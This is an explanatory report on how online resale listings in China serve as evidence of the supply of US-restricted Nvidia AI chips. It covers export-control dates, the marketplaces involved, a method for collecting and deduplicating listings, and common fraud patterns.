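# Online Listings as Evidence of Restricted GPU Supply in China

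## Restricted chips and the open resale market in China

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to hold a licence before they send the most capable AI chips to China. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games and now train and run most AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand. Many still reach China, where resellers offer them publicly on shopping sites, forums, video apps and chat groups. Journalists and researchers use these offers as evidence of the chips' availability, their prices and roughly how many have arrived. Here, a restricted chip is one that US rules barred from export to China without a licence on the date in question. A listing is any public or group post that offers such a chip, or a computer built around it, whether or not the poster has one to sell.

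In July 2025, several Chinese distributors were advertising the GB200, a cabinet-sized system that was then Nvidia's top product, on their social media accounts. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), a Financial Times investigation, found that the advertisements listed consistent prices and described the stock as "available for pick up onshore". One distributor told the reporters it had sold ten of the systems at close to 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) each, but they could not verify this.

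Such an advertisement contains four claims: the product is a GB200, the vendor has it, it is in mainland China, and it sells for about 40 million yuan. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

An outsider can identify the product only from a name and some pictures. The vendor may already have the goods (stock held) or may only know where to get them once a buyer commits (access to supply), and the same wording can describe both. Wu and Olcott found distributors already advertising Nvidia's B300 in July 2025, when the industry expected mass production to begin only in the fourth quarter, though these distributors did present it as future stock.

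In November 2026, sellers began offering thousands of B300s after a new US rule curbed Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Two people familiar with the offers said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. B300 servers were also on sale in Shenzhen that week. A count of B300 offers that month that ignored location would have combined hardware on sale in China, where US rules bar it, with hardware that may never have entered the country.

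A listing gives an asking price, which may differ from what a buyer pays. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that an October 2026 quote for an eight-chip H200 server did not confirm that anyone had bought the machine.

Even if all four claims are true, it does not follow that anyone broke US export law, because that also depends on the product and when it crossed the border.

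### The products, and the difference between a card and a server

Nvidia's chip names are short, and the differences between them matter legally. The letter usually indicates the generation: A for Ampere, H for Hopper, B for Blackwell.

| Product | What it is | Usual form on the resale market |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data-centre GPU launched in 2020 | Card or eight-GPU server |
| H100 | Its successor, launched in 2022 | Card or eight-GPU server |
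| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Card or eight-GPU server |
| H800 | An H100 with slower links between chips, made for China | Card or eight-GPU server |
| H20 | A Hopper chip with far less computing power, made for China | Mostly eight-GPU server |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell data-centre GPUs; the B300 is the upgrade | Eight-GPU server |
| RTX 5090 | Blackwell gaming GPU that can also run AI models | Card |
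| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell workstation GPU with three times the 5090's memory | Card |

A card carries a single GPU and plugs into a slot in an ordinary computer. In this trade, a server is a complete machine with processors, memory, networking and usually eight GPUs on a shared board. The B200 servers that Wu and Olcott describe were about the size of a large suitcase, weighed close to 150 kilograms with packaging, and came with the software needed to plug them straight into a data centre.

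Confusing eight-GPU servers with individual GPUs throws off both prices and quantities by a factor of about eight. In mid-2025 a B200 server cost between 3 and 3.5 million yuan in China, or 375,000 to 437,500 yuan per GPU, including the rest of the machine. A listing for "B200, 3 million" is therefore plausible for a server but far too high for a single GPU. Similarly, "ten units in stock" could be ten GPUs or eighty. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore separated server listings from card listings when it recorded Chinese sellers' advertised stock in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

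The word "rack" is even more misleading. The Financial Times uses it for both the suitcase-sized B200 machine and the GB200 system, which fills a whole cabinet and usually holds 72 GPUs. The more than tenfold price difference, from 3 million to 40 million yuan, is mostly due to how much hardware the buyer gets.

### Which chips were restricted, and when

The US Commerce Department sets limits on chip performance. Nvidia has repeatedly designed slower chips to fit under them, and the department has sometimes then restricted those too, so the list of restricted chips changes from year to year.

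| Date | US measure | Products affected | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | A100 and H100 need a licence; Nvidia later offers the H800 instead | In force, with a licensing route since January 2026 for the H200 and comparable chips |
| October 2023 | Wider controls | H800 needs a licence; Nvidia later offers the H20. The H200, B200, B300, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are over the limits from launch | In force, except that the H200 can now get a licence |
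| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stop | The US relented in July 2025; China then restricted H20 imports |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Licensed H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers | H200 | Licences exist, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |

President Trump cleared H200 exports to approved Chinese customers in December 2025 in return for a 25% cut of each sale, and by May 2026 Washington had licensed roughly ten firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A rule of 13 January 2026 requires officials to review each application individually and sets conditions that include third-party testing and protection against remote use by prohibited parties. Beijing then held up the imports. In mid-July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress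 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August.

Shipments did not last long. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped sending AI chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) puts sales of the licensed Hopper chips at $2.4 billion in the latest quarter and notes that Nvidia had excluded Chinese data-centre revenue from its forecast.

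Some reports give much larger numbers, which should be read with caution. House records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The outlet's earlier article said, without giving a source, that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting onward shipment. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips sold for that total would have cost $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200 anywhere. Either most of those chips were still unsold or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

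### Why the date of a listing matters

An A100 listing of any date is weak evidence of smuggling, because it rarely shows whether the chip was imported legally. Chinese companies bought A100s legally for about two years, and those machines are still being resold. Traders were asking up to 600,000 yuan for an A100 server in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Such a server may be a data centre's old equipment, or it may have been imported illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the scale of the illegal trade, and the research group's database includes three alleged A100 cases, involving 400, 60 and 6 chips.

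The inference is much stronger for the H100. In August 2022, before the H100 was generally on sale, US officials told Nvidia that it needed licences to export both the A100 and the H100 to China, so no H100 stock could be left over from a period of unrestricted export. CNAS found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and its stock figures are for December 2024. An H100 that was actually in mainland China at that time had almost certainly got there in breach of US rules. The inference is slightly weaker for chips that have arrived since January 2026, when licences became possible for chips comparable to the H200.

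By contrast, Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for China. It could sell the H800 there freely until October 2023, and it sold far more of the H20. Epoch AI estimated that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, equivalent to the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 listed for sale during the ban in spring 2025 was therefore a then-restricted chip that had very probably entered the country lawfully, so the listing would be almost no evidence of smuggling.

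How strongly an H200 listing suggests an illegal export depends on its date. Before December 2025, it was as strong a sign as an H100 listing. In the first half of 2026, licences existed but hardly any chips shipped under them, so the inference barely weakened. From August 2026 there were about 20,000 licensed H200s on the mainland, and EconoTimes reports that intermediaries moved smaller amounts. A vendor can now claim that its H200s were imported legally, and nobody can disprove this from the listing alone. The listing is still some evidence of an illegal export, because the known deliveries went to two internet giants that wanted the chips for their own use, and those chips are unlikely to have reached a trader selling a few loose H200s.

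In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an published a procurement result for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, naming Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology as the supplier. The university is on the US Entity List, so American firms need special permission to sell it controlled goods. The procurement result gives more detail than most listings, but EconoTimes points out that it does not confirm delivery or identify where the cards came from.

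B200 and B300 listings are the clearest evidence, since the US has announced no licensing route to China for either chip. Listings for the two RTX products are harder to interpret because, although both are restricted, Nvidia makes weakened versions for the Chinese market. According to *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026), a digest on the site ChinaTechNews, Nvidia made a cut-down model after the US limited sales of the RTX 5090. The legal version is called the RTX 5090 D, so a listing that omits the "D", in haste or on purpose, makes a legal gaming card look like a restricted one.

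### Why vendors advertise in the open

Chinese law gives resellers little reason to hide. Lawyers familiar with the rules told Wu and Olcott that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips in China is legal as long as the relevant border tariffs have been paid. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* repeats this statement from the Financial Times article, so it adds no independent support. Epoch AI also treats sale within China as lawful. The offence is under US law and applies to those who sell or send the chips to China. American prosecutors have pursued such people more and more actively. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling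 Network* (2025). A shopkeeper in Shenzhen who buys from an importer and sells to a local data centre is much less exposed to such prosecution.

"Grey market" is a better name for this part of the trade than "black market", which newspapers often use. A grey market is resale outside the maker's authorised channels, and it can be legal where it happens even if exporting the goods there was a crime. Nvidia penalises the buyers commercially, by refusing to service or repair the chips.

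Vendors also need to reach buyers they don't already know. Large Chinese technology groups with operations abroad cannot easily buy restricted chips without breaching US rules. Wu and Olcott found that the main customers were instead independent data-centre operators, along with firms on the Entity List and smaller companies in technology, finance and health care. These buyers are scattered and have no account manager at Nvidia. Epoch AI points out that resellers are visible because they are looking for clients, while a company that arranges its own imports has no reason to post anything. Listings therefore show the part of the trade that depends on finding new customers.

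The lawyers' opinion dates from July 2025, and Beijing has since added its own import restrictions. After Washington approved the H200, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it. By August 2026, an import needed case-by-case approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) that buyers with US permission for up to 100,000 chips each were to keep most of them outside the mainland, and that regulators told them they could use Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime.

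These measures govern imports, and the published accounts of the customs block do not describe a ban on reselling chips already inside the country. A public university also probably would not have printed its supplier's name in October if officials treated the purchase as contraband. But the block makes it much harder to meet the lawyers' condition that the tariffs be paid, because an importer cannot pay duty on an H200 that customs will not admit. Anyone who brings one in without approval must hide or misdescribe it, and so risks breaking Chinese as well as American law. It is unclear how far a later seller of the chip would share that legal risk. The ChinaTechNews digest describes a Chinese ban on Blackwell GPUs for AI work, which firms were evading by paying double the usual price. If that is right, the companies that use the chips face at least as much pressure as the shops that sell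 them.

So far vendors do not seem deterred. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million in late November 2026, and one Shenzhen vendor in Stan's account freely mentioned that Russians and Iranians also buy from him. If Chinese authorities did act against resellers, many would probably move their offers into private chats, and public listings could fall sharply while the supply of chips stayed the same.

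## Where listings appear and how they are collected

Outsiders could miss vendors moving into private chats, depending on which channels they watch. The channels differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the vendor, quantity and price.

### The channels

Alibaba's Taobao is China's largest shopping site, and JD.com is especially popular for electronics. Listings on both sites have a title, photographs, a price and a named shop. Chinese e-commerce law requires most shops to display their business licence, so researchers can often trace a shop to a registered company and can identify vendors better here than through any other channel.

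Shop prices are also easy to record, at least for cards. In early 2026, Taobao vendors were offering gaming cards that workshops had rebuilt with blower coolers, which push hot air out of the back so that many cards can sit side by side in a server. WhatPSU's *Custom GeForce RTX 50-Series Blower-Style GPUs Emerge on Taobao* lists the cheapest model at 3,999 yuan and the RTX 5090 at 28,999 yuan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Blackwell gaming GPUs go through blower-style transformation* covers the same cards, but both articles rely on the hardware site VideoCardz, so they count as one observation. Quantities are less reliable because shops enter their own stock figures, which may not match what they hold.

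Xianyu (Goofish in English) is Alibaba's second-hand site. Private individuals and small traders sell there under nicknames, which makes them harder to trace. In June 2025 TechPowerUp reproduced Xianyu photographs of many unbranded cards described as "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo". Some boxes in the background had labels for the RTX 4090 and the much weaker RTX 4070, perhaps as a disguise. The photographs suggest a trader with a lot of stock, but the exact quantity is unknown.

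An auction price can be closer to the real selling price if the auction has ended and the buyer has paid. TweakTown's *Sanctioned GeForce RTX 5090 makes its way to a Chinese auction site* reported a price of over $4,000, about twice the card's US launch price. The card was scarce worldwide at the time, so the export ban explains only part of that price.

Forums give vendors more freedom. Baidu Tieba is a huge collection of discussion boards that traders also use as an informal marketplace. A vendor can post a few lines with a phone number and no price. Some also mention how many chips they have, and the stock figures that CNAS published came from Tieba. ZOL, a hardware site with dealer prices and its own forums, may host the same trade, but CNAS did not search it.

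Posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, a photo and video app called RedNote abroad, are more like advertisements. Wu and Olcott found H100s, H200s and RTX 5090s on both apps. They also describe pictures of packages with the logo of Supermicro, an American server maker, and clips of vendors testing machines for buyers. DIGITIMES dates the open promotion to May 2025 and mentions after-sales support. Its prices and its sales total for one distributor match those in the Financial Times, so its report probably isn't independent.

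People also post videos about chips that they are not selling. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting NVIDIA AI GPUs he bought* covers a video in which an unidentified businessman shows what he says are 25 Supermicro servers containing 200 H200s. Because he claims only to own the chips, a researcher should not count the video as an offer.

Even a vendor's announcement of a sale can mislead. Caijing magazine's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s", 2026) follows a broker it calls Zhang Yilin. In September 2026 he was helping a Shenzhen company buy four servers with restricted AMD chips from an owner in Hong Kong. His group could not get the payment through, a trading company took over the deal, and Zhang earned nothing. That day he still posted a Douyin video that ended with "deal complete".

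WeChat, China's main messaging app, is harder to observe because users talk in closed groups and post to Moments, a feed that only their contacts can see. Wu and Olcott describe social media groups that match offers and requests from hundreds of traders and data-centre suppliers. Messages between brokers can detail price and delivery, but they rarely identify the owner of the goods. Zhang told Caijing that this is because owners can't tell real customers from competitors and onlookers, and are afraid that someone will report them. Each broker between the owner and the buyer lowers the risk of being reported.

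One broker, whom the magazine calls Zhou Zijie, flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 to look for B300 servers. He spent most of his time online, setting up groups and sifting messages. On the third day he found a tip that a server owner was staying at a hotel in the Zhuzilin area. Zhou estimated that forty or fifty people were waiting there, and everyone he asked was also a broker. If each had posted an offer for that owner's machines, a researcher counting posts would have recorded forty or fifty vendors when there was only one possible source of goods.

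Telegram might serve brokers who deal with buyers abroad, since the mainland blocks the app but Hong Kong does not, though this too is a guess. If vendors use public Telegram channels, these should be much easier to search and archive than WeChat groups, because anyone can read them and every post has a date.

### The CNAS search

The best-documented search of these channels is in the June 2025 CNAS paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They ran automated searches of Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, then checked every result by hand to see whether it claimed to offer a restricted chip. They looked only for H100 and H200 products, the most popular data-centre chips released after the controls began. This excluded the older A100s that Chinese companies had bought legally.

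CNAS found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for cards. They came from around 70 vendors, an average of just under two listings each. CNAS also published a spreadsheet of the listings that had photographs, so other people can inspect part of the evidence.

The manual check is needed because a search for "H100" can also return cables, coolers, rentals and repair services, but the check cannot catch every false offer. Grunewald and Fist think at least some of the listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and they treat the results mainly as evidence that a smuggling trade exists.

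The search did not cover Xianyu, Douyin, Xiaohongshu or chat groups, and it did not include any Blackwell chips, which by mid-2025 were the most sought-after products on the market. Grunewald and Fist say it was not exhaustive even for the three sites it covered. They also doubt that it caught the larger sales, because a big buyer can get a better price and more reliable delivery by negotiating with suppliers further up the supply chain. These gaps make the count too low, fake and duplicate listings make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

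Two newspapers had made similar counts a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising openly online in July 2024. Many promised delivery within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. According to Epoch AI, the Journal's reporters spoke to 25 of these vendors and the Times's reporters spoke to 11.

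The counts look consistent, though one covers stores and the other distributors. If some distributors ran two stores each, the 100 stores and 70 distributors could be the same group of people. CNAS warns that some of its 70 vendors may run several online shops.

Similar totals also do not show that the searches found most of the vendors. Estimating how many they missed requires knowing how many vendors appeared in both searches, so each search has to record names as well as a total. Suppose the Journal and CNAS each listed 70 vendors, and 35 appeared on both lists. The Journal would then have found half of the vendors on the CNAS list. If it had also found half of all vendors, there would be about 140 in total (70 × 70 ÷ 35). With 60 names in common, the estimate would be only about 82. Both estimates would probably be too low, because the most conspicuous vendors turn up in every search.

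### The JD.com listings of May 2026

In mid-May 2026, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were visiting China, X users noticed three restricted cards on JD.com. According to Zafar, in *China's Largest Retailer, JD, Is Selling Banned NVIDIA RTX 5090*, the RTX 5090 was listed at 35,999 yuan, the desktop version of the RTX PRO 6000 at 76,999 yuan, and the server version at 91,999 yuan. The listings soon disappeared.

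The shop used the name "AI Hardware JD Self-Operated Zone". On JD.com, "self-operated" normally means that JD itself is the seller, so some people concluded that sales of these cards in China now had official approval. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* describes the shop instead as a third party that rented space on the platform. It relies on X user MEGAsizeGPU, who said the shop had a history of selling unofficial cards, including RTX 4090s after the US had banned their export. The same user said the listings came down once people were discussing them on X.

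The listing's removal is poor evidence of whether the shop had the cards. JD.com had good reason to take down an offer of real smuggled cards, because Washington had just cleared it to buy H200s and it probably didn't want the publicity, but it had just as much reason to take down a fake offer. The shop may also have withdrawn the listing itself, either because it had sold the cards or because it never had any.

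Chinese customs rules are another possible reason. On 15 May, China added the RTX 5090D V2, a weaker card made for the Chinese market, to its list of banned imports, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Peddie notes in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the ban covers only that model, so it did not apply to the three cards in the shop. A nervous seller or platform might still have removed similar products.

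The shop's history is more informative than the removal, because a seller that has handled unofficial cards before can probably get more. However, this history comes from a single X user. Zafar calls the cards "definitely smuggled" in the headline but "most likely" smuggled in a subheading, and offers no evidence that the shop had any cards. In a full copy of the shop's pages, the business licence would have identified the operator, and customer reviews might have shown whether anyone had received a card.

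### A repeatable procedure

A collection that others can check starts with a written list of search terms. Model names alone are not enough, because vendors write them in several ways ("H100", "H 100", "H100 80G"). Words for the form of the product, such as 整机 (complete machine), 八卡 (eight cards) and 模组 (module), help narrow the results. For gaming cards, "Turbo" or 涡轮 usually means a blower cooler. Both the Xianyu and the JD.com listings used "Turbo".

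The trade also has its own vocabulary. Caijing uses these four terms throughout:

| Term | Literal sense | Meaning in a listing |
|---|---|---|
| 现货 (*xianhuo*) | Spot goods | In stock, according to the vendor |
| 期货 (*qihuo*) | Futures | For delivery later, often in weeks or months |
| 货主 (*huozhu*) | Owner of the goods | The party that controls the chips |
| 居间 (*jujian*) | In between | A broker |

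In September 2026, vendors were asking more than 15 million yuan for a B300 server in stock in Shenzhen, while a purchase contract from 8 September set a price of 10.3 million yuan for one that would arrive in four to eight weeks. A researcher who combined prices for in-stock and later-delivery servers could mistake a change in delivery terms for a change in price.

Vendors on moderated sites may also misspell a model's name or use a nickname. These terms are hard to guess in advance, but a researcher can pick up new ones from listings already found and search again with them. The researcher also needs to record when each term was added to the search list. Otherwise, the extra listings found with new terms will look like market growth.

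Every record should include the date of capture, the date of the post and of any later edit, the address of the page, and the account's name and permanent number. The number is needed because vendors can change their names. An undated price is close to useless in a fast-moving market. The asking price of a B300 server in stock in Shenzhen rose from between 5.5 and 7 million yuan in April 2026 to more than 17 million on 10 October.

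Researchers should archive a listing before they contact the vendor or publish, since either may lead to its removal. They need at least a screenshot of the whole page. The page's source code, the original image files, any video, and the shop's licence page and reviews are also worth saving. Public web archives provide an independent date, but they often fail on pages that require a login. A researcher can also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with a third party. Weekly visits to the page then show when the price changed or the listing disappeared.

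Classification begins by sorting posts into offers to sell, requests to buy, rentals and other types. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) describes two would-be customers who each wanted to rent 128 H100 machines in July 2026. The "units" were eight-GPU servers, so each request was for 1,024 GPUs. Neither request belongs in a count of chips for sale. A computing provider told SMM that no single supplier could deliver so many in one cluster. Since both requests were for the same number, they might have come from one customer through two brokers.

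For real offers, the record needs the exact model, the form (card, module or server), the quantity with its unit, the location, and whether the vendor claims to have stock. Memory size helps identify a card but can mislead. The RTX 5090D V2 has less memory than the 32 GB RTX 5090, but the original RTX 5090 D has the same amount. WhatPSU also reports rumours of a modified RTX 5090 with 96 GB, as much as an RTX PRO 6000. The server's brand should have its own field. CNAS points to Chinese retailers advertising servers from Chinese manufacturers such as Inspur that contain restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests that some chips enter the country as separate parts and are installed in servers there.

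### From ten listings to four vendors

The last step is to merge duplicates. A shared company licence, phone number or WeChat ID is a strong link between two listings. A shared photograph or block of text is a weaker link, because vendors copy from each other and brokers pass on the owner's pictures. One workable rule is to merge two listings if they have one strong link or both weak ones. The ten listings below are invented examples.

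| No. | Channel | Offer | Company or phone | Photograph | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taobao | H100 card | Company A | P1 | T1 |
| 2 | Taobao | H100 card | Company A | P1 | T2 |
| 3 | JD.com | H200 card | Company A | P2 | T3 |
| 4 | Tieba | H100 server | Phone 1 | P3 | T4 |
| 5 | Tieba | H200 server | Phone 1 | P4 | T5 |
| 6 | Douyin | H200 server | Phone 1 | P4 | T6 |
| 7 | Xianyu | H100 server | None | P3 | T4 |
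| 8 | Tieba | H100 server | Phone 2 | P3 | T7 |
| 9 | Tieba | H100 server | Phone 2 | P5 | T8 |
| 10 | Xianyu | H100 card | None | P6 | T9 |

The ten listings count as four vendors. Company A runs the three shops behind listings 1 to 3, so they count as one vendor. Listings 4, 5 and 6 share a phone number. Listing 7 has no number, but its photograph and text match listing 4, so it counts as the same vendor. Listings 8 and 9 belong to the holder of a second phone number. Listing 10 matches none of the others, so it counts as a separate vendor.

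Listing 8 is difficult to assign to a vendor because it has the same photograph as listings 4 and 7 but a different phone number and text. If a shared photograph were enough to link listings, those under the second phone number would be grouped with those under the first, leaving three vendors. Accepting only strong links would make listing 7 a separate vendor and bring the total to five. It makes sense to publish the full range of three to five, along with the rule behind the preferred figure.

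Merging vendors does not establish how many servers there are. If listings 4 and 7 both mention 20 H100 servers, these are probably the same 20. The two phones may also belong to separate brokers offering one owner's goods, which would explain the shared photograph. There would then be two vendors but only one stock. It is therefore best to keep all ten original records and mark the links between them instead of deleting the duplicates.

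### Limits on access

Even the public channels are only partly open. Shopping sites may hide search results from visitors who have not logged in, and block automated searches. Opening an account usually requires a mobile number, which Chinese phone companies register to a real identity, so the platform can connect searches to a person. It may also tailor results to the account, so that two researchers see different listings for the same search. Running the same search from several accounts gives some idea of how much the results vary.

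Joining a chat group requires an invitation, and brokers often demand proof that a buyer is serious. Zhou asked potential customers for a business licence and bank records. One customer sent him fake screenshots of large transactions. A researcher who is unwilling to lie will have trouble passing these checks.

Researchers can reach further into the trade through personal introductions. Gamers Nexus, an American hardware channel, planned a trip of about 20 days through Hong Kong, Taiwan and several mainland cities. Its *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) recounts how it found middlemen, repairers and users by asking each person to introduce the next. Ferreira likewise describes buying restricted chips in Shenzhen as a matter of asking the right person. This approach shows how the trade works, but the people found this way are not a representative sample, and another team would meet different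 ones.

The number of listings can fall while supply stays the same if moderators delete posts or vendors move to private chats. Researchers can guard against misreading such a fall by tracking a legal product with the same search tool. If listings for both products fall together, a fault in the tool or a general change on the site is more likely than a drop in supply. If only listings for the restricted chip fall, moderators may still have targeted them for deletion, so researchers would also have to check whether vendors had moved to other channels.

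The risk to people is more serious than any of these technical problems. CNAS warns that collecting such data inside China, especially together with Chinese citizens, could bring retaliation from the security authorities. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could include research on restricted chips. Gamers Nexus says that a government detained at least one member of its team during the project, but does not say which government or why. Caijing's detailed report shows that journalists in China can sometimes cover the trade openly, though a domestic business magazine may have more freedom than someone collecting evidence for a foreign think tank.

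Researchers also hold information that could harm the vendors. Merging duplicate listings requires the vendors' phone numbers, which are personal data under Chinese law. Replacing each number with a hash still allows matching, but a plain hash gives little protection because a computer can quickly try every possible Chinese mobile number. Including a secret key in the hash calculation, and storing the key apart from the data, prevents this.

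## Fake, fraudulent and misleading listings

A listing that remains after duplicates are merged can still be false. The vendor may have no goods, or may have a different card from the one in the title. Researchers should note what seems wrong with a doubtful listing, because different kinds of false listing distort a count in different ways.

| Kind of listing | Vendor's motive | Visible signs | Error in a count |
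|---|---|---|---|
| No goods, stolen deposit | Theft | Low price; pressure to pay outside the platform | Adds chips that do not exist |
| Counterfeit or relabelled hardware | Selling a cheap or dead part at a high price | "Untested" in the text; chip surroundings that don't match the model | Adds a restricted chip where there is only an old or dead one |
| Card without its GPU or memory | Selling the shell after using the valuable parts elsewhere | Low price; no sign of the card running | Can count one GPU twice, in the shell and in its new card |
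| China-only or older model under a restricted name | A higher price, or simple haste | Memory size or part number that contradicts the title | Right number of chips, wrong model |
| Bait price | Collecting enquiries | Placeholder or very low price; "ask for a quote" | Adds stock that may not exist and lowers the average price |
| Old post | Often none; sometimes to attract enquiries | Old date; price far from the current level | Counts past stock as present stock |
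| Broker without goods | Commission | Vague location; text or pictures that also appear elsewhere | Counts one owner's stock several times |

A listing can fit more than one row. Most documented cases involve gaming cards. Few cases involving data-centre GPUs have become public, and most of those are contract disputes in which nobody has proved fraud.

### Payments for goods that never arrive

In February 2021, during a worldwide shortage of gaming cards, the general manager of a Taiwanese company told a buyer that his firm had at least 5,000 RTX 3090 cards on order from a distributor, and showed him a preliminary purchase agreement. The buyer paid NT$31.2 million, about $1.1 million at the time, for 2,000 cards. When the cards did not arrive, the manager produced bank transfer forms. The Taipei District Court (臺灣臺北地方法院) convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to one year and ten months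 in prison. Even if his paperwork had been genuine, it would have shown only an order and some payments, which is weak evidence that a vendor has any cards.

In a smaller case from Hangzhou, a man saw a short video offering cut-price gaming cards on 5 November 2026 and messaged the vendor, who quoted 9,300 yuan for an RTX 5080. The vendor sent him a link to a shop where the price was much higher, blamed the platform's "price protection", and steered him to a shop on a second-hand site, where he paid 10,200 yuan. The order was soon marked as received, and a fake customer service agent persuaded him to share his screen. Another 5,600 yuan then left his account. Luo and Zhong (2026), in *比市面便宜近万元？* ("Nearly 10,000 Yuan Below Market?"), put his total loss at over 15,800 yuan. The local police account 平安西湖 gives the same story in *小伙刷到英伟达显卡降价近万元，立即下单，被骗15800余元* (2026). Both versions come from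 one police station, which was still investigating.

The sums are far larger for servers, but it is harder to tell fraud from a failed deal. In June 2026 the Chinese company Maixinlin agreed to buy 128 AI servers from Xingyun Technology for 890 million yuan, and paid a deposit of 266.88 million. Xingyun was due to deliver all the servers by the end of September but delivered none. Under a revised schedule it had to deliver the first 16 by 31 October, but it supplied only their serial numbers and did not say where the machines were, according to the hardware news site MyDrivers' *8.9亿元服务器大单告吹！2.67亿元订金交了* ("890-Million-Yuan Server Order Collapses", 2026). On 1 December Maixinlin announced that it was cancelling the contract and wanted its deposit back by 11 December.

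Xingyun blames its supplier, to which it had passed 262 million yuan of the deposit. The supplier has promised to cover the losses, but Xingyun holds a performance bond of only 27 million yuan, about a tenth of what it paid. MyDrivers does not name the chips, but the price of just under 7 million yuan per server would fit a B300 machine, at the top of the range that Shenzhen vendors were asking in April. A signed contract with a deposit this large is much better evidence of supply than a forum post, but no machines had been delivered after five months.

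### Relabelled, stripped and misnamed cards

In 2023, Nvidia was working with JD.com, Douyin and other platforms to remove counterfeit gaming cards from Chinese shopping sites, according to *NVIDIA Ramps Up Battle Against Makers of Unlicensed GeForce Cards*, by TechPowerUp news editor T0@st. Little-known brands had relabelled cheap cards during the cryptocurrency boom. One of them, 51RSIC, sold a desktop "RTX 3070 TiM" that seems to have used a laptop chip, and the model name was apparently made up.

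The campaign also covered genuine products. Nvidia asked the sites to remove cards from its older Turing and Pascal generations and wanted to stop sales of refurbished cards, many of which had probably come from cryptocurrency mines. A fall in listings during this period would therefore be weak evidence of how many counterfeits there had been.

Fakes kept appearing on the second-hand market. Tom's Hardware's *GPU scam resells RTX 3090 as a 4090* describes a Chinese video maker who took apart a Palit RTX 4090 that looked untouched and found a chip from the previous generation inside. Someone had ground down the chip's surface and printed the newer chip's code on it. UNIKO's Hardware covers an Asus RTX 4080 Super that contained a laptop RTX 3060 chip with a false marking. A repairer identified the chip by the arrangement of the tiny capacitors around it, which differs between models. A buyer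 can see these capacitors only by taking off the cooler.

By 2026 a shortage of memory chips had raised card prices and made such frauds more profitable. *DRAM shortage fuels fake GPU scams* (Tom's Hardware) describes a video in which a Chinese repairer known as Brother Zhang found another laptop RTX 3060 chip, this time with fake memory, in a card sold as an RTX 4080. He also came across a broken RTX 4090, bought for about $222, whose chip was a piece of plastic with a 2030 production date (Tom's Hardware, *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*).

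Other sellers remove the chip without replacing it. Zuhair's *A User Spends Around $1,000 On “Second-Hand” NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* reports two Chinese cases of cards without a GPU or memory, and TechRadar's *Buyer beware* covers a similar one from Hong Kong. In Germany, one seller took €4,050 from two buyers for hollow RTX 5090s in 2026. MyDrivers' *RTX 5090现空芯骗局！玩家花1.4万买到显卡壳* (2026) reports that one of them paid €1,800 for a card that cost at least €4,999 new. He had insisted on meeting the seller in person but had no computer with him to test the card.

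Parts missing from a stripped card may still be in use. Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for servers, and a GPU taken from one card can go onto another board. If the stripped card and the rebuilt one are both on sale, a count of listings will include two GPUs where there is one.

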